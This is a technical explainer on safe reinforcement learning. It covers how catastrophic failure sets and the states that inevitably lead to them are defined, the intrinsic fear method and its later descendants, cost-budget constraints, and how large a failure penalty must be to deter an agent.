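# Defining Catastrophic States in Safe Reinforcement Learning

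## Failure states and the states that lead to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. This works badly where a single error can injure a pedestrian or wreck a turbine. Safe reinforcement learning aims to produce agents that avoid such catastrophic states, ideally during training as well as afterwards. Before any method can do this, someone must define which states are catastrophic and then work out which other states lead to them. The second step is necessary because a state can look safe even when no action can prevent a catastrophe.

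### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action; one step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

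An MDP is a tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,r,\gamma)$, where $\mathcal S$ is the state space, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward or crash penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

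A Markov state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a car approaching a wall, the state must include the car's speed as well as its distance from the wall.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there on. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, in essence, as

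$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function answers a slightly finer question: what can the agent expect if it takes action $a$ now, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and only then follows $\pi$? For the best possible policy it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

which means that the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next. An agent that knows $Q^*$ has no need to plan. It takes the action with the highest number.

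This set-up doesn't forbid any outcome. For the can-collecting robot, a flat battery carries a penalty equal to three cans. If searching on a low charge collects many cans and seldom drains the battery, the best policy is to keep searching and have people rescue the robot occasionally, which may be acceptable when only cans are at stake.

### The failure set and what surrounds it

The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states that the designer declares catastrophic in themselves, such as a car having hit the wall or a robot lying on the floor. The designer must add anything they want to forbid to this set. A convenient way to represent it is a margin function $g(s)$ that is negative inside $\mathcal F$ and non-negative outside, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) does.

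The safe set is smaller than "everything outside $\mathcal F$". It contains only the states from which the agent can stay out of $\mathcal F$ for ever:

$$\Omega=\{s\in\mathcal S:\ \text{some policy starting from } s \text{ keeps } s_t\notin\mathcal F \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

All other states make up the unsafe set, which therefore consists of the failure set and every state from which no policy can prevent failure.

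The idea has many names. Rao and colleagues call $\Omega$ the viability kernel and also require the policy to succeed against every disturbance an adversary could choose. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) uses its title as the term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The meaning of "safe" also varies. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every state that has not yet failed, including that of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not reached the ground. Its "viable" states are roughly the safe set as defined here.

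Eisele and colleagues study noisy environments. If random pushes can be arbitrarily large, no policy can guarantee that it will avoid failure forever. They therefore use an approximate definition, which counts a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The designer must also choose $T$ and $\delta$, and both choices affect which states count as viable.

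### A car that has not hit anything yet

A car driving straight towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 4 seconds to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². It averages 10 m/s while braking, so it covers 40 m. Any state at this speed with less than 40 m of road left belongs to the unsafe set.

At 30 m, for instance, the car is intact and the wall is still some way off. Full braking brings it to the wall after 2 seconds at 10 m/s. Braking later, or more gently, only makes the impact harder. In general, a car with speed $v$, maximum braking $a$ and remaining distance $d$ is in the unsafe set when

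$$\frac{v^2}{2a}>d.$$

Suppose a designer protects the car with a rule based only on the failure set, which vetoes any action that would put the car into the wall at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car moves 2 m per step, so the rule vetoes nothing until the car is about 2 m from the wall. By then every action fails, and the veto comes some 38 m too late. A useful rule has to act at 41 m, because one more step of coasting would leave the car at 39 m, too close to stop.

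The unsafe set depends on the machine as well as on the wall. If braking power is halved, for example on a wet road, the 40 m stopping distance becomes 80 m, although the failure set is unchanged. If the speed is doubled instead, the distance becomes 160 m. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) derives the same quadratic growth for a point mass. It also shows that the unsafe set and the failure set coincide for a system without momentum, which can stop instantly. In a simple grid world, where the agent steps from square to square, avoiding the failure set can therefore be enough.

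The calculation is usually harder than it is on a straight road. With room to swerve, a car may escape from states in which braking alone would fail. LaValle's harder example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane cannot avoid a crash from anywhere inside, the entire cave belongs to the unsafe set, and so does any state outside from which it can no longer avoid entering. Most machines have no one-line formula for the boundary like the car's, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of the classical grid-based computation at systems with about six state variables.

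### Three meanings of "near-catastrophic"

Because the exact unsafe set often cannot be determined, designers use several notions of a state dangerously near failure. These notions sound similar but cover different states.

A state that leads to failure can be defined in three ways. The first is by distance, where failure is only a few steps away along the shortest route. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to define its danger zone. The second is by irreversibility, where the agent is unlikely to be able to get back to where it started. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) traces an early version to Moldovan and Abbeel, who in 2012 required the agent to guarantee its return to an initial safe state. The third is by membership in the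 unsafe set, the states from which failure will come whatever the agent does.

In the car example, failure states differ from the states that lead to them. The car can coast or brake while it moves forward, and once it has stopped it can back away unless the reverse gear has jammed. Here, "few steps" means within 2 seconds of the wall.

| State of the car | Within 2 seconds of the wall? | Able to get back? | Collision unavoidable? |
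|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 5 m from the wall | Yes (1 second) | Yes | No, it needs 2.5 m to stop |
| 40 m/s, 120 m from the wall | No (3 seconds) | No | Yes, it needs 160 m to stop |
| 5 m/s, 50 m from the wall, reverse gear jammed in a narrow alley | No (10 seconds) | No | No, it can stop and stay there |

The last row adapts LaValle's example of a car that cannot back out of a dead-end alley. LaValle describes the car as trapped but leaves it out of the region of inevitable collision, because it can still avoid crashing. Whether a designer should treat this state as catastrophic depends on whether having to retrieve the car is acceptable.

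A fixed count of steps works poorly here because the distance a car covers in 2 seconds grows in proportion to its speed, while its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. At 20 m/s, both distances are 40 m. At 40 m/s, the count covers only 80 m of the 160 m the car needs to stop, so every state it marks is one from which the car can no longer stop in time. At 5 m/s, it covers 10 m when the car needs only 2.5 m, which makes the car needlessly cautious.

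The count has the advantage of needing little information, since records of past crashes are enough to label the steps that came before them. To judge irreversibility, the designer needs a set of states to return to and a policy meant to reach them. To judge whether failure is unavoidable, the designer must know or learn what every available action would do.

### Judgement and calculation

Deciding whether a state is catastrophic is a judgement about what matters, while deciding whether a state leads to a catastrophic one is a calculation when the dynamics are known and a prediction when they are not. A better calculation or prediction cannot correct a mistake in the judgement. The 40 m figure is exact for the wall, but it does not account for a cyclist whom the designer left out of the failure set.

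Eisele and colleagues write that failure states are "typically easy to define" and that the non-trivial problem is telling viable states from unviable ones. This is fair for a walking robot, since everyone agrees on what lying on the floor looks like, but it is less true in other domains. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers from computer science, engineering, finance and medicine and found no general definition of risk in them. Their own list of things an agent should avoid ranges from falling into a hole to losing profit on a stock, and they acknowledge "some subjectivity" in it because people outside the system decide what to include. Falling into a hole is easy to identify, but someone has to decide how large a financial loss counts as a catastrophe.

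An earlier paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), reduced that decision to choosing a single number, a reward threshold $\tau$. Its aim was to let agents learn on industrial plants without damaging them. It calls a transition fatal if its reward falls below $\tau$. The test uses the reward of one step rather than the return, the sum over many steps, where good steps could hide a ruinous one. A state is "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. It is "critical" if the agent can still escape but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The car is critical at 41 m and supercritical at 39 m.

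Their test case was a simplified gas turbine, which produces more power with more fuel but also begins to hum, which can damage it. They set $\tau=-1$. In their equations, the reward for arriving in a state with a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 4 is about 2.7, more than twice what the optimal policy earns on average. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the next reward is 1.1 and the one after that is −2.0, which is below $\tau$. Holding the fuel steady or raising it leads to a worse result.

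To find a way back from critical states, Hans and colleagues changed the Q-function so that it no longer adds rewards up:

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\min\big[r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'}Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\big].$$

A policy that maximises this quantity makes the lowest future reward as high as possible, so later gains cannot compensate for a fatal step.

### Limits on states and limits on average cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning nevertheless does add things up. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, gives the agent a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside the reward and limits the expected total:

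$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward and $b$ a budget that the designer picks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning. Designers can fit a failure set into it by charging a cost of 1 for each step inside $\mathcal F$ and nothing elsewhere.

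With a positive budget, the constraint then allows failures. Suppose that a crash ends the trip, that there is no discounting, and that $b=0.01$. A car that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the constraint exactly, so a fleet of such cars making a thousand trips a day would average ten crashes a day. With discounting at $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the expected cost, so even a policy that is certain to crash at that step meets the constraint.

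Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, cite a budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks. They accept positive budgets for wear or battery use, where some cost is tolerable if it stays low on average, but reject them where any cost means catastrophe. In those cases, they set the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so if the expected total is zero, the probability of ever entering the failure set must be zero. The problem is therefore the positive budget more than the framework. A small positive budget still limits the risk, because Wachi and colleagues show that, without discounting, the probability of ever failing cannot exceed the expected number of failed steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the risk at 1%.

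Wagner and colleagues report, however, that existing algorithms given a zero budget tend either to keep violating it or to become so cautious that they barely do the task. Wachi and colleagues likewise expect stricter formulations to yield lower reward, and they base the choice of formulation on how much safety the problem requires.

The alternative is to limit every step separately. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) requires $c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w$ at every transition, for a fixed limit $w$. In one example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Dropping the glass once violates the constraint, however many times the robot has released it correctly. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) draws the same contrast for limits on the mean cost of each step, where a lower cost at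 one step cannot offset an excess at another.

A constraint that forbids failure at every step also rules out the unsafe set, even if the designer specified only the failure set, because an agent can obey it forever only by staying in the safe set. For example, the car at 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall, braking as hard as it can, obeys "do not touch the wall" for the next 33 steps but hits the wall on the 34th.

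## Intrinsic fear and the steps before a catastrophe

Lipton, Kumar and colleagues based a method called intrinsic fear on the number of steps before a crash. They introduced it in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and revised it in 2018. The method trains a classifier to recognise the last few steps before a catastrophe, then penalises the agent for entering states that resemble them. It was meant to stop a popular kind of agent from repeating catastrophes that it had already learned to avoid.

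### Why a Q-network forgets

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that approximates the Q-function. After each transition, training moves the estimate $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a').$$

The transitions usually come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm samples at random. If the agent kept its estimates in a table, the entry for a cliff edge would not change until the agent went back there. A network keeps all its estimates in the same weights, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others.

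Lipton and colleagues describe a cycle they call the Sisyphean curse, after the figure in Greek myth who has to push a boulder uphill forever. The agent crashes often and learns a safe policy from those crashes. The safe policy then produces data with hardly any crashes. As training continues on this data, nothing keeps the estimated value of the fatal actions low, and the policy can drift back to one that crashes. A replay buffer that holds the last million steps contains no crashes once the agent has gone a million steps without one. Sampling from the whole history only slows the process, because crashes make up an ever smaller share of the data.

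Other papers report the same symptom. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports sudden drops in performance late in training, but attributes them partly to the general instability of approximating a Q-function over a large state space. It relays the advice to save the network that scored best in testing. This works for a video game, where training can stop, but not for an agent that has to keep learning.

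Missing crash data may therefore not explain the whole problem. The 2018 control paper tried to supply the data by restarting some episodes from the starting states of earlier crashes. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling failures more often and found no gain over the ordinary DQN. They ruled out another explanation, suspected by some colleagues, that the trouble arises because a DQN learns about the best policy while following a different, partly random one. Expected SARSA, a variant that learns about the policy it follows, did no better on the two toy problems.

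### Avoidable catastrophes and danger states

Lipton and colleagues define an avoidable catastrophe as a state that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should never visit. Their main example is a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Danger states are those within a fixed number of steps, the fear radius $k$, of a catastrophe, and together they form the danger zone. Because closeness depends on steps rather than metres, a fast car 20 metres from a pedestrian may be closer to a catastrophe than a parked car one metre away.

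The method depends on two assumptions. The agent must have a detector, such as an impact sensor, that registers a catastrophe once it has happened. Good policies must also gain little from entering the danger zone. The 2016 text assumes that an optimal policy never comes near a catastrophe, and the 2018 revision relaxes "never" to "rarely".

A sensor can meet the first assumption, but the second is a claim about the task that the designer may get wrong. Lipton and colleagues give the counterexample of a pot of gold at the edge of a cliff. They think driving is different, since a car should never have to come within a split second of killing someone. They also exclude problems in which a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the steps before a catastrophe then look like all other steps.

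### Training the fear model

The method runs a second network, the fear model $F$, alongside the DQN. (The 2016 text calls it the danger model.) Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition in the replay buffer, as a DQN normally does.
2. When the detector reports a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than $k$ steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
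3. After every step, the fear model trains on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with label 1 and half from the safe buffer with label 0.
4. The DQN trains on a target reduced by the fear model's output:

$$y_t^{\mathrm{IF}}=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-\lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. It starts near zero and grows to its full value over a set number of steps, because an untrained fear model would penalise states nearly at random.

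The separate danger buffer counters forgetting. Crashes make up half of every batch used to train the fear model, even after they have almost disappeared from the DQN's own data. The penalty also takes effect before a crash. Q-values drop some steps before the cliff edge, so a policy that drifts towards it can turn back without having to fall again.

Lipton and colleagues treat $F$ as the probability of a catastrophe within $k$ steps, but training on equal numbers of danger and safe states inflates it. If 1% of all recorded states belong in the danger buffer, equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state that precedes a catastrophe 1% of the time gets a score of 50%. The output still ranks states correctly, but a designer who chooses $\lambda$ as if $F$ were a true probability will set the penalty far too high.

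The labels also differ slightly from the definition. The 2018 revision measures distance along the shortest route to a catastrophe, whereas the algorithm counts steps along the route the agent took. If an agent walks up to a cliff edge, wanders off and falls 50 steps later, the algorithm puts the first visit to the edge in the safe buffer.

### What the penalty can cost

Subtracting $\lambda F$ changes the objective, so the policy that is best under the penalty may be worse at the original task. Theorem 1 limits the damage. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward per step (with discounting, a correspondingly scaled return) and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy under the penalty. Then

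$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

With the penalty applied, $\pi^*$ would lose at most $\lambda$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its steps, so its penalised return would be at least $\eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon$. By definition, $\tilde\pi$ has a penalised return at least as high. Its real return is at least as high as its penalised return, because the penalty only subtracts.

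How much this guarantees depends on $\lambda$. Lipton and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ for their Atari games and $\lambda=40$ for a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 for the Atari games, or half a percent of the largest possible return, and at most 0.4 for Adventure Seeker. With a bound of 0.4, an agent that could have earned 0.9 per step might earn only 0.5 without contradicting the theorem. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025, the bound at $\lambda=40$ is 1, which guarantees nothing because returns lie between 0 and 1.

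The theorem also doesn't limit how often the agent fails, only how much reward it gives up. Finding how large a penalty must be to make failure unattractive takes a separate calculation.

Theorem 2 bounds the value lost when the fear model is an imperfect classifier trained on $N$ examples and the agent plans with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ no larger than the true $\gamma$. The bound has two parts. The first comes from the classifier's errors; it grows with $\lambda$ and shrinks as $N$ grows. The second comes from planning over a shorter horizon, and it disappears when $\gamma_{\text{plan}}=\gamma$. A shorter horizon reduces the first part because errors add up over fewer steps, so a designer with few examples should shorten the agent's planning horizon. This trade-off is awkward for a safety method because the examples needed to train the classifier include catastrophes.

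### Five environments

In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals that number. The player can step left or right, and falls off if the position goes below 0 or above 1. A good policy steps right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but then kept switching between that policy and one that always steps right, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level. With a fear radius of 5 and a penalty that reached full strength after 1,000 moves, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

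Cart-Pole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave either side of the screen, which makes four kinds of catastrophe. An ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues first gave the fear model a short radius and got mixed results. Some agents survived for millions of steps after a few hundred catastrophes. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a score above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each failure. By then the agent could no longer save the pole, so the danger zone was inside the unsafe set. In the better runs, scores between 0.1 and 0.5 gave a gradual warning. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20.

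Setting $k$ well therefore requires some of the knowledge that the method was supposed to do without, because the designer needs to know roughly how many steps the agent needs to recover. Lipton and colleagues chose 5 for Adventure Seeker because a player can escape with only a few steps' notice. They found that Cart-Pole needed a larger $k$ by watching agents fail.

The other three environments are Atari games, all with a fear radius of 5. Lipton and colleagues labelled each loss of a life a catastrophe, although the player has three lives.

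- In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for air. Intrinsic fear brought a much higher score but a similar rate of lost lives. The agents lost fewer lives early on, then moved to a style of play that traded more lives for more points.
- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, agents with intrinsic fear scored well above the DQN.
- In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. The DQN never scored in the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agents with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

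These results support intrinsic fear more as an aid to learning than as protection from catastrophe. The Freeway agent benefited because the penalty gave it some guidance long before it scored its first point. In Seaquest, the penalty did not stop the agent from losing lives, and it is not clear that it should have. Lives are a resource in this game, and a good player has to go near the fish to shoot them. Labelling each lost life a catastrophe provided plenty of data, but it violated the assumption that good policies stay away from the danger zone.

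### Does the best player stay out of the danger zone?

Adventure Seeker breaks the same assumption, and it is simple enough to show by how much. Each move shifts the player by 0.01, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Five steps to the right cover about 0.05, so a fear radius of 5 gives a danger zone of roughly 0.95 to 1. There is a second one at the bottom of the hill, where no good player has any reason to go. (Taken literally, the shortest-route definition would cover the whole hill, because normally distributed noise can in principle throw the player off from anywhere in a single step.)

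Since the reward rises up to the edge, the best policy climbs until the added risk of falling outweighs the added height. For a player who turns back at a fixed point, each extra 0.01 of clearance cuts the risk of a fall by a factor of about seven. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best turning point is about 0.947, and noise carries the player above 0.95 on roughly 40% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, a fall loses ten times as much future reward, and the best turning point drops to about 0.936. The player still spends about one step in eight inside the zone.

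So $\varepsilon$ is between 0.12 and 0.4 here, and with $\lambda=40$ the bound on the loss is between about 5 and 16. Since an agent can earn at most 1, Theorem 1 guarantees nothing for the environment that Lipton and colleagues designed to demonstrate the problem.

The method still works there because the safe part of the hill gives nearly as much reward. An agent that turns back at 0.85 still receives about 0.85 per step, roughly a tenth less than the best policy. The penalty easily forces this retreat, since one step uphill adds only 0.01 in reward, and at $\lambda=40$ a rise of 0.00025 in the fear model's output cancels it. If all the reward lay in the top 0.05, the agent would lose nearly all of it by retreating to the same point. Lipton and colleagues offer a realistic version of the hill in which a domestic robot barber receives more reward for a closer shave, and the catastrophe lies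 just past the closest one.

### The first catastrophe

Intrinsic fear cannot prevent the first catastrophe, because the danger buffer is empty until one has happened. It may also fail to prevent the first catastrophe of each new kind. For example, a Cart-Pole agent that has only dropped the pole has no examples of the cart running off the screen. Even the successful Cart-Pole agents needed a few hundred failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

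One way around this problem is to give the agent examples of danger. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) did this in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where the episode ends without penalty if the agent enters a fatal state. They recorded 38 sequences of three moves towards the fatal state and 38 of moves in other directions. A network with an external memory then compared the agent's latest moves with these recordings and gave a negative reward when their similarity to the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

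Intrinsic fear had a modest effect on survival. Episodes could last up to 150 steps. They averaged 115 steps without intrinsic fear, 129 with a threshold of 0.25, and 135 with a threshold of 0.60. At 0.95, where only a near-exact match counted as danger, the average fell to 108. The agents hardly ever did their task, with an average task reward of about 0.001 at best, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that had a known good policy to imitate.

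An older version of the fear signal, which compared single images instead of sequences, made the agent perform worse, and episodes shrank to 61 steps on average. This signal was always slightly negative, so every step reduced the agent's total reward, and the agent did best by ending the episode quickly. Any per-step penalty carries this risk. In Adventure Seeker, a fear model that gave a score of 0.05 everywhere would subtract 2 from the reward at each step at $\lambda=40$, twice the maximum reward for a step.

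The recordings also shift work back to the designer, who must already know what the approach to a catastrophe looks like. The algorithm in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead assigns a negative value to novelty and relies on mentors who know a safe action, though not necessarily every catastrophic one. In principle, this covers catastrophes that nobody has seen yet, but it also assigns a negative value to harmless new situations.

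### Learned danger penalties in 2026

Recent work on learned danger penalties comes largely from driving and robotics. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a term $\lambda F$, as intrinsic fear does, but computes $F$ using a learned model of the environment. The model predicts the next few steps, and $F$ combines the predicted probability of a violation with the model's uncertainty. A situation can therefore raise $F$ because the model's predictions are uncertain, even if nothing like it has ended in a crash. When $F$ passes a threshold during training, an expert takes over, and the agent learns from the expert's actions.

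Their algorithm also adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, raising it when average fear exceeds a target $F_0$ and lowering it otherwise. The designer no longer has to choose between 0.5 and 40 for $\lambda$, but must choose $F_0$ instead. Because $F_0$ limits an average, long stretches of calm driving can offset a moment of great danger, as with any positive cost budget.

Hu and colleagues tested their system, SAGE, on 100 held-out scenarios built from recorded traffic and on harder versions in which other vehicles behave dangerously. They compared it with SAC, a standard algorithm without a fear term, and with FNI-RL, an earlier driving method with a fear penalty but no expert takeover.

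| Method | Collision rate, normal traffic | Collision rate, dangerous traffic | Average speed, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.4 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.1 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.9 m/s |

The cars with a fear signal collide much less and drive only slightly slower, so they don't avoid collisions just by driving very slowly. It is unclear how much of SAGE's advantage over FNI-RL comes from its fear signal, since SAGE also learned from an expert. A penalty discourages dangerous actions but doesn't rule any of them out, and a car that collides in 8.8% of ordinary scenarios is still far from safe.

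Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Brain-SAD* that FNI-RL's fear depends only on the current state, so it barely reacts to the action's consequences or other drivers' intentions. In their example, a car drives straight ahead in two scenes that look alike, but in one a neighbouring vehicle is about to turn across its path. They instead compute fear from imagined continuations of the scene. Part of their objection is about what the state description includes. If the state included the neighbour's intention, a penalty on states could differ between the two scenes. Rong and colleagues do add each neighbour's relative speed and heading to the state.

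A learned penalty can also go wrong as the agent changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned reward signal may become inaccurate once the policy moves beyond the data used to train the signal. A fear model faces this risk whenever the agent finds a new way of doing its task, as the Seaquest agents did. Forgetting also remains a problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed every one or two million steps. A robot might lose a leg and later get it back, for instance. Existing methods generally could not both stay within the safety limits and remember what they had learned. The limits were mild, such as a maximum running speed, so the result is about forgetting constraints rather than catastrophes.

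The closest descendant of the fear model is used in a safety filter rather than as a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. Like Lipton and colleagues, they keep separate buffers of safe and unsafe experience so that the network does not forget failures as they become rare. They also give less weight to states further ahead of a fall, because it is less certain that the fall was already developing. The filter uses an ensemble of these networks, weighted towards the most pessimistic predictions, and changes the robot's chosen action just enough to keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast. $H$ still has to be chosen with care, because longer horizons caught more of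 the delayed failures but made the network harder to train and could leave the robot too cautious when conditions changed.

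## How large a penalty for failure must be

The simplest way to use a failure set is to give its states a large negative reward and train the agent as usual. Unlike intrinsic fear, which penalises the steps before a catastrophe, this penalty applies only to the catastrophe itself, so the designer does not have to say which other states are dangerous. The difficulty is making the penalty large enough that no reward can outweigh it.

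*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) derives a penalty size that is sufficient under certain assumptions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies more generally when a finite penalty is enough. Both analyses assume deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state always has the same result.

### Deriving the penalty

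Thomas and colleagues modify the MDP so that an agent that enters the failure set stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. They also assume that from any state in the unsafe set, the agent fails within $H$ steps whatever it does.

Suppose the agent is in the safe set and can either stay there or leave. Leaving is most attractive if the agent can put off the crash for all $H$ steps and earn the maximum reward in the meantime. With discounting, the rewards before the crash are worth $r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and the charges from the crash onwards cost $C\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The agent's return cannot exceed the difference between the two:

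$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent stays, it can avoid failure for ever. At worst it earns $r_{\min}$ at every step, which adds up to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is therefore always better if $(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^H C<r_{\min}$, or

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

With this penalty, an optimal policy that starts in the safe set never leaves it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives:

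| Steps from mistake to crash ($H$) | Penalty per step, for ever ($C$) | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The last column is $C/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted sum of all the later penalties. Many simulators end the episode at a crash, so they apply the penalty only once, and it has to be as large as this sum. Using the formula's 0.11 as the one-time penalty would make it a hundred times too low.

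The proof contains a small error. In the assumption, the $H$ steps start at the first unsafe state, but in the proof they start at the action before it. The exponent should therefore be $H+1$, which raises the three values of $C$ to 0.12, 1.76 and 153.

### The delay before the crash

The crash is equally bad in all three rows of the table, but the time between the agent's mistake and the crash differs. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its size, and the agent may collect 500 rewards before receiving it. The designer therefore has to make the penalty large enough to deter the slowest failure, even if a faster one does more damage.

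The car from the first section needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. If it is slightly too close to the wall to stop in time, full braking can delay the collision by almost 4 seconds, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, $C$ must exceed 0.49. At a top speed of 40 m/s, the delay doubles and the bound rises to 1.23.

The length of a step matters even more. If the controller acts every hundredth of a second and $\gamma$ stays at 0.99, the same 4 seconds become 400 steps and the bound rises from 0.49 to 55, even though the car, the wall and the brakes are the same. To keep the penalty small, the designer would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.999.

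The formula also shows when a penalty is unnecessary. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6 and $H=10$, the bound on $C$ is about −4.9, so the loss of future rewards is enough to deter a crash. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, $C$ must exceed 1.1, because the agent could otherwise crash to avoid further negative rewards.

### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues apply a single penalty when the agent enters the failure set. They compare this penalised problem with a constrained one, in which the agent may choose only among policies that never fail. They call a value function safe if every policy optimal under it avoids failure from anywhere in the safe set and solves the constrained problem.

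They prove that a finite threshold exists above which every penalty produces a safe value function, if the time from entering the unsafe set to failure has an upper limit $T_f$. With the table's rewards and discount factor, their formula gives thresholds of about 13, 177 and 15,274, close to the single penalties listed there.

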